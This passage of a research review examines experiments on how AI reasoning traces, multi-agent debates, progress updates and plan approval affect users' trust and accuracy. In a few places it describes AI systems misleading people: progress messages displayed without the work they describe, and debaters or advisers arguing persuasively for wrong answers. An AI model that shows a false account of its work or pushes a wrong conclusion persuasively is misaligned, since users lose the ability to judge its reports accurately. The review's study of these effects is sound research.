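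Part of the explanation is that people can judge whether a text is clear as soon as they have read it, but they can judge whether it helped only if they later learn the right answer. Participants solving the logic problems never learned the right answers while they worked, and users of assistants often don't learn them either. Someone who follows wrong advice about two painkillers and feels fine the next day may give the assistant a good rating. Similarly, participants in the study by Palod and colleagues called traces helpful and then accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

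Preference and accuracy are also separate measures. Seventeen of the 18 people who tried ReTrace preferred one of its diagrams to the raw text. They had just spent an hour answering questions about traces, and the diagrams helped with some of those questions, so the preference was reasonable. But it is weak evidence of what they would want after asking an assistant a simple question, such as when a shop closes.

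In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, plain steps were rated clearest and also led to the best results in finding faulty steps. These ratings, given as people read each text, matched performance better than their overall vote did. Students were most determined to verify a reply before using it when the model had not been asked for reasoning. On a scale from 1 (would definitely check) to 5 (would not check), they gave these replies 1.84, compared with 2.30 to 2.64 for the other formats. The extra text seems to have made checking feel less necessary.

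A display that users like can still have value, since lower frustration is a benefit even if scores stay the same. A pleasant layout might also get people to read a trace they would otherwise skip, and they have to read it to find its errors. One participant who tried ReTrace said that valuable insights in a raw trace can be missed "because I just give up on reading it". A designer can find out whether people who do read the trace notice mistakes only by including wrong answers in the test.

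## Experiments that show several agents

A discussion among agents can show a user which agents contributed, what each argued and whether they disagreed. In the painkiller example, a user could see which agent objected to the first draft and why. Researchers have mostly studied these kinds of information separately. Of six experiments published between 2024 and 2026, most measured opinions, attention or written work. Only two, both about checking factual claims, tested whether a discussion helped people tell true claims from false ones.

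### Who contributed

Knowing which agents contributed to an answer helps a user judge it only if the agents have different information or do different things. Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026), in *Who Did What?*, built a working system whose agents specialised in finding facts, explaining topics, analysing data and suggesting ideas. Participants used it for office tasks, such as deciding which of two features a company should keep developing for its app. Each of the 121 people in the analysis used one of four versions of the system.

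| Version | What users saw | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | The names of the agents involved, above a single answer | 31 |
| Long text | The names and the purpose of each agent, above a single answer | 32 |
| Merged picture | One figure with the symbols of all the agents involved, beside a single answer | 28 |
| Separate pictures | A figure beside each agent's own contribution | 30 |

The symbols included a light bulb for ideas and a magnifying glass for finding facts. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction with the information about the agents, their trust in the system and their workload. None of these ratings differed significantly between the versions.

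With about 30 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Workload scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 on a 20-point scale, so that difference is about 2.7 points, or 13 on a 100-point scale. Comparing everyone who saw pictures with everyone who saw text lowers it to about 9 points on the 100-point scale. The result therefore makes a large difference in workload unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed one as small as the 1.7 points that Fernandes and colleagues measured between showing a summary and showing only the answer.

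Rapp and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. For ratings of effort, the data fit "no difference" 20 times better than "some difference". For one question about trust, the data fit "no difference" only about twice as well, which is very weak evidence.

Every version gave users some information about the agents, so the experiment compares only ways of presenting that information. Even a bigger sample could not have shown whether having it makes any difference. The tasks were also open-ended, so nobody counted how often users accepted wrong answers.

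In interviews with 20 of the participants, five per version, the separate pictures drew the most favourable comments. One person said they could go straight to the contribution they needed. Interviewees mostly treated the merged picture as decoration, and some found the long text confusing because they could not tell whether it was part of the answer. But only the version with separate pictures divided the answer into separate contributions, so people may have liked the layout more than the pictures.

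The interviews also suggest a risk that users may treat the agents as independent sources. One person trusted an answer more because it came from the "factual information" agent. Another reasoned that "if all the angles check out", the answer was probably true. But all the agents ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the labels described their jobs and not separate bodies of knowledge.

### What the agents argued

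Users can check the arguments they are shown, provided they read the ones they disagree with. People often prefer information that fits what they already believe, a tendency known as confirmation bias. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a debate among AI characters could counter this bias. In its system, GPT-4 played characters such as a space scientist and an environmentalist, who argued about whether humans should colonise space. Forty people, mostly students, explored four controversial topics with this system and four with ArgumentSearch, a search engine that sorts web passages by whether they support or oppose a proposal.

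Eye tracking showed that people in the debates looked 16% longer at arguments against their own view than at arguments for it, after an adjustment for the amount of text. With the search engine, they looked 10% longer at opposing arguments. Only the difference in the debates was statistically significant, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the debates were better at reducing confirmation bias.

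That conclusion needs a direct comparison of the two differences, which the main analysis does not include. Two systems with similar effects can easily produce a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other. There was also little confirmation bias to reduce, since people using either system looked at opposing arguments for at least as long as those they agreed with.

People changed their position in 38% of cases after looking at a debate and 32% after a search, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.33). However, they became less supportive of the proposal in 24% of cases after a debate, compared with 12% after a search. Since the topics included abortion and corporate taxes, the experiment can't show whether these changes brought people closer to a right answer.

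Some participants wanted the debate to reach a conclusion. One complained that they "couldn't find a clear solution", and several noticed that later rounds repeated earlier points. Without a conclusion, users have to weigh the arguments themselves. That may be the right approach for a topic like abortion, but it is a poor way to answer a question about two tablets.

The arrangement of the arguments can also affect how people use them. *PERSPECTRA* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early trials with eight researchers, participants complained that there was too much information and that it was hard to follow who was responding to what. The finished system looks like an online forum. Users can open a separate thread for each topic, invite particular agents into it, and see a map that labels each contribution as, for example, a claim, a rebuttal or a question.

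Eighteen people used both this forum and an ordinary group chat with several AI characters to write short research proposals. With the forum, they did more analysing and evaluating, revised their proposals more often and improved them more. The paper's title credits this to choosing one's own experts, but the forum also added threads and the map, and the experiment did not test these features separately. Both versions had several agents, so the experiment can't show whether a discussion works better than a single reply.

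More revision helps someone developing a research proposal over an hour, but it would mostly be a drawback for someone with a quick question.

### When the debate reaches the wrong verdict

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues), presented in 2026 at AAAI, a major AI conference, describes ED2D, a fact-checking system that gives users a conclusion. Two teams of four agents debate whether a claim is true or false. They make opening statements, rebut each other, debate freely with evidence from Wikipedia, and close. A panel of judge agents then scores both teams on criteria such as factual accuracy and source quality, and the position of the team with the higher total becomes the verdict. All the agents are copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

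The debate made the verdicts more accurate. On 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes checked in the first half of 2025, ED2D was right 78% of the time. GPT-4o was right 60% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned step by step with retrieved evidence. Users could benefit from the more accurate verdicts without reading any of the debate.

To test how reading the debate affects people's judgments, Han and colleagues had 200 people each judge ten true and ten false claims. Half the participants got claims on which ED2D had been right, and the other half got claims on which it had been wrong. Within each half, groups of 25 saw the claims alone, with ED2D's verdicts and full debates, with the Snopes articles, or with both. The first two columns of figures below average the results for true and false claims. The last column estimates how readers would do overall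 by weighting the results by how often ED2D was right and wrong on the 448 claims.

| What readers saw | Correct when ED2D was right | Correct when ED2D was wrong | Estimated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 65.5% | 64.2% | 65% |
| ED2D's verdict and debate | 80.8% | 47.0% | 73% |
| Snopes article | 87.2% | 82.0% | 86% |
| Both | 90.2% | 71.8% | 86% |

ED2D's verdict and debate raised accuracy by about 15 points when the verdict was right and lowered it by about 17 when it was wrong. People who saw only the claim happened to agree with 66% of ED2D's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, while people who read the debates agreed with 81% and 53%. The material therefore increased agreement with ED2D by a similar amount whether or not it was right.

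The debates still improved readers' accuracy overall because ED2D was right much more often than it was wrong. By the same figures, the debates would help on average as long as slightly more than half the verdicts were right. But readers would reach 73% accuracy with the debates, while someone who accepted every verdict would reach 78%, because readers rejected more right verdicts than wrong ones.

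Adding ED2D's debate to the Snopes article produced no overall gain. The debate helped by three points when it agreed with the article and hurt by ten when it contradicted the article. These effects cancelled out because ED2D was right more than three times as often as it was wrong. A persuasive AI debate can therefore undo part of the benefit of a reliable source on the same screen.

No group in the experiment saw ED2D's verdict without the debate, so it can't rule out that the word "false" alone would have influenced people just as much. Palod and colleagues compared reasoning with an answer alone, so their results are better evidence of what the reasoning adds. Han and colleagues also never gave the same reader both right and wrong verdicts, and people who meet an obviously bad argument might become warier of the next one.

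Encouragingly, people who had read debates with right verdicts later judged ten new claims without help and got 76% of them right, compared with 67% for people who had seen no explanations. They may have learned how to question a claim. Han and colleagues did not give this test to people who had read debates with wrong verdicts. Those people may have learned bad habits instead.

### Two debaters or one adviser

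ED2D's readers saw a debate that the judges had already decided, but in other experiments people judge the debate themselves. Researchers originally proposed this so that humans could supervise AI systems with greater knowledge than their own. The researchers hoped that exposing a falsehood in a debate would be easier than defending it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of AI debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues cite its result that people without expert knowledge reached up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading-comprehension questions. The answers to such questions can be found in a text, and readers usually have no strong feelings about them. Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether debate would still help when people already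 held firm opinions.

Researchers recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and participants could question them. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, each lasting about 11 minutes.

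Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate but slipped from 61% to 60% after a session with the single adviser. The paper's breakdown of the single-adviser sessions implies that people agreed with 62% of the adviser's right positions and 39% of its wrong ones before hearing it, and with 84% and 63% afterwards. The adviser was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong, while a debater's opponent could point out the flaws in a misleading argument.

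The comparison puts a single adviser at a greater disadvantage than everyday use would. An ordinary assistant tries to give the right answer and usually succeeds on simple questions. If people kept accepting 84% of right advice and 63% of wrong advice, they would reach 79% accuracy with an adviser that was right 90% of the time, compared with the 70% they reached with debate. The two methods would lead to equal accuracy if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Debate looks most useful for questions where a single model is unreliable, but the user may not know in advance which questions those are.

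People were also less overconfident after a debate. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after the single adviser. Always reporting 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, only slightly worse than the debate result.

According to the paper, people with mainstream views benefited more from debate than sceptics did. Their accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with the single adviser, compared with 5 points higher for sceptics. But the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.13), so it may be due to chance.

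Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge debates. GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate, about the same as the human participants, and up to 78.5% accurate when the researchers gave it a personal profile modelled on one of the participants. A user who wants one answer might therefore lose no accuracy by leaving the debate to an AI judge, and would save 11 minutes, but would then have to decide whether to trust the judge.

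### Pressure from agents that agree

Agents often agree, and a display can make their agreement very noticeable. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects people by varying the number of agents while keeping the arguments the same. The 93 participants chatted with one, three or five AI characters about self-driving cars and violent video games. The characters supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. In the groups of three or five, each character presented a few of the arguments that the single character presented alone.

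When the characters disagreed with the participant, three of them moved opinions about half a point towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single character moved opinions 0.16 points away. Five characters did not have significantly more effect than one. When the characters agreed with the participant, five made opinions more extreme than three did, but neither group differed significantly from a single character.

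Influence did not simply increase with the number of agents. Song and colleagues suggest that people felt too much pressure from five opponents and resisted. That is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

The effect on how much pressure people felt was more consistent. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate statements such as that they had to agree. When discussing self-driving cars, people who met five characters gave an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.1 for people who met one. For video games, the averages were 3.7 and 2.9. In written comments, one person who met a single character mentioned pressure, as did four who met three characters and six who met five. One of them described the experience as "kinda like mean girls but with AI".

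Participants did not find the arguments more convincing when more characters presented them. About a third called the opposing arguments accurate and convincing regardless of the number of characters, and ratings of how informative the characters were did not differ significantly either. Any extra influence therefore seems to have come from participants not wanting to differ from the group.

Some features of the experiment may have strengthened the pressure. A host character announced when the others all agreed, and two participants said this made them feel left out. Participants in the five-character group were also about seven years younger on average than those in the other two groups, and within that group, younger people tended to report more pressure. A user who reads a finished transcript, with no names, faces or host, may feel much less pressure.

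The participants in this experiment seem to have taken the agents' agreement as mere repetition, whereas some of Rapp and colleagues' interviewees took agreement as a sign that an answer was true. The difference may lie in how the agents appeared. Song and colleagues' characters were interchangeable members of a group, but the idea agent, research agent and data agent in Rapp and colleagues' study looked like colleagues who had each checked the answer in their own way.

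### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Whether agreement should increase a user's trust depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely, all three will be right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and all three will be wrong with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

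0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5%.

Three copies of one model are unlikely to behave like this. They learned from the same data, so if one learned something false about a drug, the others probably did too. Suppose that on 150 of every 1,000 questions, all three copies give the same wrong answer because they learned the same error. On the other 850, each copy makes 50 mistakes independently of the others. Each copy is still right 80% of the time, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

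| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree and are right | 512 | 709 | 800 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 8 | 150 | 200 |
| They disagree | 480 | 141 | 0 |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 98.5% | 82.5% | 80% |

When the agents share most of their errors, they agree far more often, but their agreement raises the chance of a right answer only from 80% to 82.5%. A user who treats that agreement as three separate opinions will be much too confident. The display looks most reassuring in the last column, where the agents always agree and their agreement doesn't make a right answer any more likely.

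Adding more copies doesn't help. When five agents agree, they would be right 99.9% of the time if their errors were independent, but only about 81% of the time if they shared misconceptions on the same 150 questions. That is slightly less than with three agents, because each extra copy can make a stray mistake on a question the others get right, which reduces correct agreement, while all the copies still agree on the 150 questions with a shared misconception.

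These numbers are invented, and the real overlap between copies varies with the subject and how the system works. Agents that read one another's drafts before answering may also copy mistakes they would not have made alone. An elaborate debate does not remove the problem. In ED2D, eight debaters and a panel of judges, all running on GPT-4o, still reached the wrong verdict on 99 of the 448 claims.

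Agents share fewer errors if they draw on different information. In the painkiller example, the agent that looks up official guidance can correct a mistake that every copy of the model would otherwise repeat. Using models from different companies, as some commercial services do, could help for the same reason, although models trained on similar text may still share misconceptions. The number of separate sources behind an answer is more informative to users than the number of agents that endorse it, because three agents that cite the same web page can all repeat the same error.

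## Experiments on progress reports during a wait

Reading a trace, summary or discussion takes time, which is a drawback when someone wants a quick answer. A progress report may avoid this delay, because people can read it while they wait. "Searching three sources" describes actions, and a company can generate it from the record of the tools an assistant uses. Reasoning text gives grounds for the answer, which users have to follow and judge. The two can be hard to tell apart. The one-line report in the painkiller example, "Checking whether ibuprofen and paracetamol interact", sounds like a search, but an assistant could display it without looking anything up.

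### Visible work on a travel website

The best-known evidence is older than today's AI assistants. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people look for a flight on a simulated travel website. Some got results at once, while others waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Those who waited saw either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with a changing list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found. Everyone received the same flights.

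People then rated the service's value on a seven-point scale by answering questions about its quality and whether they would use it. The average was 5.36 for people who saw the list and 4.96 for people who saw only the bar. Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion: people value a service more when it appears to be working for them.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant website and a slow one, then chose between them. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% did. *The Labor Illusion* concludes that people can prefer the longer wait. Visible work clearly made waiting more acceptable, but the evidence that people preferred it is weaker. If the groups were equal in size, about 37 of 59 people chose the slow site that showed its work, and a majority that small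 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

A third experiment was designed to separate the effect of information from the effect of apparent effort. Before the search began, some people saw a list of about 100 websites, which indicated how much work to expect but did not show it happening.

| Wait | What people saw | Perceived value (1 to 7) | Perceived effort (1 to 7) | Sites they thought the service had searched |
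|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Results only | 4.76 | 5.07 | 19 |
| None | List of sites, then results | 4.97 | 5.13 | 25 |
| 30 seconds | Progress bar | 3.82 | 4.59 | 21 |
| 30 seconds | List of sites, then progress bar | 4.49 | 4.75 | 53 |
| 30 seconds | Progress bar and running list | 5.13 | 5.50 | 28 |

People who read the list in advance and then waited thought the service had searched the most sites, yet they valued it less than people who watched the search. Knowing how much work the service did therefore can't explain the whole effect. But the advance list produced about half of the gain over a bare progress bar (0.67 of 1.31 points) without significantly raising perceived effort, so something other than apparent effort seems to have mattered too. The paper's statistics imply that the group with only a progress bar had 18 people, so the exact fraction is uncertain.

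Buell and Norton argue that people who see effort feel grateful and therefore value the service more. Their data fit this explanation, but two of their three questions about effort were about how expert and how thorough the website was. Those are close to questions about quality, so some link with perceived value was almost inevitable.

The amount of real work may also matter more than the paper suggests. In a fourth experiment, everyone waited 30 seconds while the service searched either 3 or 36 sites. Showing the work raised perceived value by 0.2 points for 3 sites and 0.7 points for 36. The difference between these gains was not significant, but with only 116 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

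In the last experiment, showing the work sometimes backfired. On a simulated dating website, 280 people received a "perfect match" with the same compatibility score but either an attractive or an unattractive photograph. After a 15-second wait, showing the work raised the average rating from 3.05 to 4.06 when the photograph was attractive, but lowered it from 3.23 to 2.47 when the photograph was unattractive. People apparently blamed the service for producing a poor match despite its visible effort.

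People know whether they find a photograph attractive, but a wrong answer from an AI assistant can look right to them. They may then give the assistant credit for its effort whether or not the answer is correct. Buell and Norton did not test this, because none of their services gave false information.

Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found a similar effect in food service. Customers who could see employees working perceived more effort and valued the service more. Employees who could see their customers also became more willing to make an effort, so openness could improve the service itself. This second effect doesn't apply to software, because being watched doesn't change how it performs.

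### An assistant that reports while someone drives

In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested progress reports with a voice assistant for cars. They recruited 45 people through a car company and seated them in a stationary model of a car. Each person made eight requests, four to an assistant that reported its progress and four to one that stayed silent until it had finished.

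Half the requests took 26 seconds and three steps. The others took 45 seconds and six steps, such as finding a Mr Bergheim in the user's contacts, getting his address from an email, and planning a charging stop if the battery would run low. The silent assistant made a clicking sound, displayed a message that it was planning, and began its full answer after 33 seconds. The reporting assistant gave an update every five seconds, in speech and on a screen, then a shorter summary that ended at the same time as the silent assistant's answer. The updates included interim results, such as the address, so users learned more from them than they would have from a message like "searching three sources".

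During half the requests, participants also had to keep a simulated car in its lane, which made using the assistant the secondary task. They steered with mouse clicks because the model's steering wheel did not work.

| Rating | Scale | Average change with reports | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1 to 7 | +1.2 | +0.9 to +1.5 |
| Trust | 1 to 7 | +0.3 | +0.01 to +0.6 |
| Workload | 0 to 100 | −4.4 | −8.5 to −0.4 |
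| Frustration (part of workload) | 0 to 100 | −6.4 | −12.8 to −0.1 |

Progress reports had a large effect on perceived speed. People rated the 45-second requests with reports as faster (4.97) than the 26-second requests without them (4.10). The evidence on trust and workload is much weaker, since neither result would stay significant after a standard correction for testing four main outcomes.

Workload fell slightly when people heard the reports, mainly because they were less frustrated. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected it to rise, since the reports gave people more to listen to. Mental demand and time pressure did not change significantly. In their law-school experiment, Fernandes and colleagues also found lower frustration but no drop in mental demand when people saw reasoning.

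Part of the benefit may be specific to speech. The silent assistant delivered everything in one long announcement, and participants said the same information was harder to absorb that way. Chatbot users can reread a written answer, so splitting it up may help them less.

The experiment also provides little evidence about road safety. Lane-keeping did not raise workload significantly (p = 0.053), so it may have been too easy to show whether reports distract a busy driver. The researchers collected ratings but did not measure how well people stayed in their lane.

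The experiment also cannot show whether the extra trust was justified. The assistant followed a script and completed every request, so participants had no failures to detect. Updates could in principle help users catch errors. For example, a driver who hears that the assistant has found the wrong Mr Bergheim can correct it before the car sets off.

After the eight requests, Kirmayr and colleagues asked participants how the reports should change over time. Participants wanted detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable, especially for routine requests. They wanted the detail back when a request was new, ambiguous or risky, such as one to send an email. Some preferred that the assistant just choose a fast-food stop. Participants disagreed about whether it should talk less when music was playing or passengers were present, but many wanted a way to mute it.

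These were predictions after about an hour, not records of what people did over months. They also depend on users finding out when an assistant fails, which matters for any rule that shortens reports as trust grows. A driver notices arriving at the wrong address, but chatbot users often never learn the right answer.

### Asking users to approve a plan

An assistant can also show its plan and ask the user to correct it before any work begins. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. Its six simulated tasks included exchanging money, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action as the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither.

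Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while supervising the actions mainly affected ratings of effort and performance. Neither significantly changed trust as measured by a questionnaire, or improved people's ability to tell good plans or results from bad ones.

People who could not edit the plans trusted 87% of the correct plans and 87% of the flawed ones. In that experiment, the plans showed people what the agent intended to do but did not help them tell correct plans from flawed ones.

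However, some of the flaws were minor. He and colleagues counted a plan as flawed if it lacked a necessary detail, even if the agent later worked out what to do. Without any help from users, the agent completed a credit-card task correctly 78% of the time despite a flawed plan. Its plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but it succeeded only 6% of the time because it chose an unsuitable itinerary. Users who read these plans carefully could therefore still have been wrong about the results.

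User involvement helped when there was a specific mistake to fix. On the Japan task, success rose to 22% or 23% when people could correct the agent's actions. On the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, people who edited the plan sometimes made it worse. Success fell from 95% to 75% among those who could not supervise the agent's actions. Across all six tasks, user involvement did not reliably improve success.

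A progress report requires less effort than a request for approval because the user can ignore it. If an assistant stops to ask for approval, the user can no longer spend the wait on something else, and someone who wanted a quick answer has to check a plan.

### Reviewing the steps after the task

Once an agent has finished, users can also review what it did. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Review to Reuse* (September 2026) with 20 people who regularly use AI agents. In one condition, participants saw the agent's current activity, a checklist of its progress and its final output. In the other, they could also open a diagram of the completed steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

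The tasks included screening job applicants, sorting news articles and adding customer reviews to a spreadsheet. Every run contained an error, either in the instructions or in the agent's work. With only the chat display and its checklist, a kind of progress display that commercial agents already use, participants correctly judged that the task had failed in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). With the diagram, they did so in 15 of 23 (65%).

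No run was correct, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The diagram may have worked partly by making people more suspicious. But it also helped them understand the work. They answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57% without the diagram, and suspicion alone would not explain that improvement.

The diagram helped most when the error changed the order or destination of the steps. In one task, the instructions mixed up which articles should go to a messaging service and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six people noticed the error with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. The diagram helped less in a task where the steps were arranged correctly but the agent made a factual error, taking a fictional place on an applicant's CV to be in Europe. Three of six people noticed that error with the diagram, compared with two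 of six without it.

Errors in answers to everyday questions are often like the mistake about the CV. A list of actions can show that an assistant never opened the NHS page on ibuprofen, but not that it misread the page. To find a misreading, the user has to compare the answer with the source.

Participants who compared different sources of evidence, such as the instructions and the output, judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the output. People who already suspected a problem may have been more likely to make such comparisons, so the difference does not measure how much the comparisons themselves helped. One participant who missed an error likened the output to a bank statement, where people assume the summary is right without checking every entry.

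### Information or the appearance of effort

A progress report could increase trust because it contains information about the answer, or simply because the assistant seems to be working hard. The travel-website experiments suggest that both affect how much people value a service, but those ratings do not show whether people would accept a wrong answer. Kirmayr and colleagues cite earlier research on conversation and trust to argue that updates need real content. Their experiment can't confirm this because it had no version that only displayed "working on it". They left that version out because earlier studies had found that such messages make waits seem shorter.

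An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the report while keeping the answer and the length of the wait the same. One group would see only "working on it". A second would see the same list of plausible actions for every question. A third would see a true record of what the assistant did. Some answers would be wrong, and for those the true record would contain a sign of trouble, such as a failed search.

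| Report, compared with "working on it" | Expected if apparent effort earns trust | Expected if information earns trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stock list of actions | Users accept more right answers and more wrong ones | Little change |
| True record of actions | Users accept more right answers and more wrong ones | Users accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones |

The most telling test would be a progress report that reveals a problem. Suppose an assistant reports "Could not open the NHS page, answering from memory" and then says that ibuprofen and naproxen are safe together. If people accept that answer as readily as they would after a report of a successful search, their trust did not come from the information in the report. The experiment would also need to ask what they remembered of the report, because some may have looked away while they waited.

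## What people say in interviews and observed sessions

Interviews can reveal how people interpret a display, which researchers otherwise have to guess from ratings and acceptance rates. For instance, they learned only through an interview that someone trusted an answer more because the "factual information" agent had supplied it. Researchers can also watch people use a display and ask about their reactions as they go.

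Interviews and observed sessions can reveal users' views, but they are bad for measuring how many users hold them. Suppose one user in ten finds agents' discussions confusing. If researchers interview 18 randomly chosen users, and everyone who is confused mentions it, there is an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) that at least one person will bring it up. But a sample that small gives only a rough estimate of how common something is. In one study of 18 office workers, 11 used generative AI for help with writing. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to 83%. It wasn't random, because all 18 were volunteers from a single technology company.

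Interviews also can't show whether a display makes people more accurate. In Palod and colleagues' science experiment, people accepted most of the wrong answers whose traces they had called helpful, so an interviewer who asked about those traces might have heard only praise.

### No single right amount

*Sensemaking in Multi-Agent LLM Interfaces* (Pareek, Govers and colleagues, 2026) studied how people decide whether a system with several agents is open and trustworthy. Participants looked for information and solved logic problems using five versions of an interface, each with a different combination of design choices about transparency. The study used comparative structured observation, a method in which people try alternative designs and explain how they compare. The method is meant to bring out people's reasons, not to measure which version produces the most correct answers.

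Pareek and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks" level of visibility, neither too much nor too little, which depended on the combination of task, interface and user. It varied among users with how much they knew about the task and how inclined they were to trust AI in general.

The task probably matters partly because people check different kinds of answer in different ways. Someone who asks about two painkillers can compare the answer with the NHS page, so a link may be more useful than an account of how three agents discussed the question. The only way to check the answer to a logic problem is to work through the steps. The interface matters because a thousand words of deliberation are less of a burden if they stay hidden until someone opens them. Cognitive load theory predicts that a worked explanation will help a beginner more than an expert.

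The influence of prior trust is more worrying. People who already trust AI may be satisfied with a short answer, while people who distrust it may want to see all of the deliberation. If designers gave each group what it wanted, the people most likely to accept a wrong answer would see the least evidence against it. The amount of deliberation a user prefers to see can therefore differ from the amount that would help them judge the answer.

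Pareek and colleagues also found tensions between seeing the process, having enough information and keeping effort low. The first two are easy to confuse. In the painkiller example, a user could read all three agents' drafts and still not know where any of the claims came from. An answer with one good source might contain everything the user needed, even though it would reveal almost nothing about the process.

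Kizilcec's grading experiment suggested that a moderate amount of information works best. The Goldilocks finding is harder for designers to apply, because the best amount changes from one question to the next, even for the same person.

### What builders want to see

Transparency also means different things to people who build these systems. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology organisation who had built multi-agent tools and used them in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had other roles, such as designer or product manager.

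Some people wanted open code so that others could reproduce their results. Others wanted records for auditors, diagrams of how the agents communicated, or tools to detect bias in the output. Much of the disagreement arose because they had different audiences in mind.

| | For developers | For end users |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding out why something went wrong | Deciding whether to trust the system and what to use it for |
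| Content | What each agent knew, which tools it chose and what it told the others | What the system is for, how well it works and what it cannot do |
| Form | Detailed logs and step-by-step records | Short summaries, diagrams and estimates of confidence |
| Main risk | A hidden step conceals the fault | Too much detail confuses people, or unstated limits lead to overreliance |

One participant wanted to know at every moment what information an agent had when it made a decision, because "that's where some corruption could happen". Another said that companies list what a product can do but very rarely "all the things that it can't do". A developer looking for a fault needs a record of the particular run, whereas a statement of the system's limits is the same for every question and takes only a few lines.

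Not everyone wanted developers and users to see different things. One person thought it was too early to show ordinary users the agents' work at all, but another wanted both groups to be able to jump to any point in the agents' conversation. A third imagined a group chat that people could scroll through, or a flow diagram if the agents worked in a fixed sequence. Someone else objected that an interface doesn't have to be a chat just because the agents talk to each other.

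The evidence in the end-user column also has a weakness, since it is largely what builders think other people need. These builders used their own tools, but someone who designed an agent already knows what it is for and where it tends to fail.

One participant had tested replies that included the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had considered letting users hide replies below a chosen confidence level. That would help only if the estimates were reliable, since the experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that people follow statements of confidence whether or not they are reliable.

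### The catch-22

The "catch-22" in the paper's title comes from one participant, who thought a company needs transparency to trust a multi-agent system in the long run and build it into its operations. But when the company is deciding whether to adopt the system, it first wants to be convinced that the system "actually works", and transparency is not its main concern. People demand transparency later, when they already depend on the system.

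The problem Naik and colleagues describe is closer to a delay than a true catch-22, since a company could still add a better display after adopting the system. But the same participant also said that people "have to see what the system's doing" before they will trust it, which makes the problem more circular. A buyer may need to see inside the system to be convinced that it works, while the builder waits for proof of demand before making its workings visible.

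One participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens. This is reasonable for a developer whose program has crashed, but it works less well for someone who has received a plausible wrong answer, because they haven't noticed anything unexpected. Naik and colleagues recommend providing some information from the start and making more available for investigating failures.

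An earlier paper by Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, also reports interviews with 13 builders, all at Microsoft. The two papers share three authors and a similar recruitment process, so they probably draw on the same interviews and should not count as independent findings. The earlier paper adds that these builders thought of the agents as teams of, for example, assistants and reviewers. They worried that errors would pass from one agent to the next and that agents would get stuck in loops. To recruit people outside Microsoft, the researchers also contacted 18 respondents to an earlier survey of online AI communities, but only one replied.

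### Wanting an argument and trusting agreement

People using a system they had not built asked for something more specific than a summary of its purpose. For *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 employees of a technology company, in jobs including sales, compliance, design and software engineering. In interviews that averaged 83 minutes, each person thought aloud while discussing a real problem from their work with a group of AI agents.

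The group consisted of four GPT-4 agents: a designer, an engineer, a machine-learning researcher, and Sage, which could summarise the conversation and propose a plan. The system chose the next speaker partly by each agent's confidence that it had something to contribute, and limited message length.

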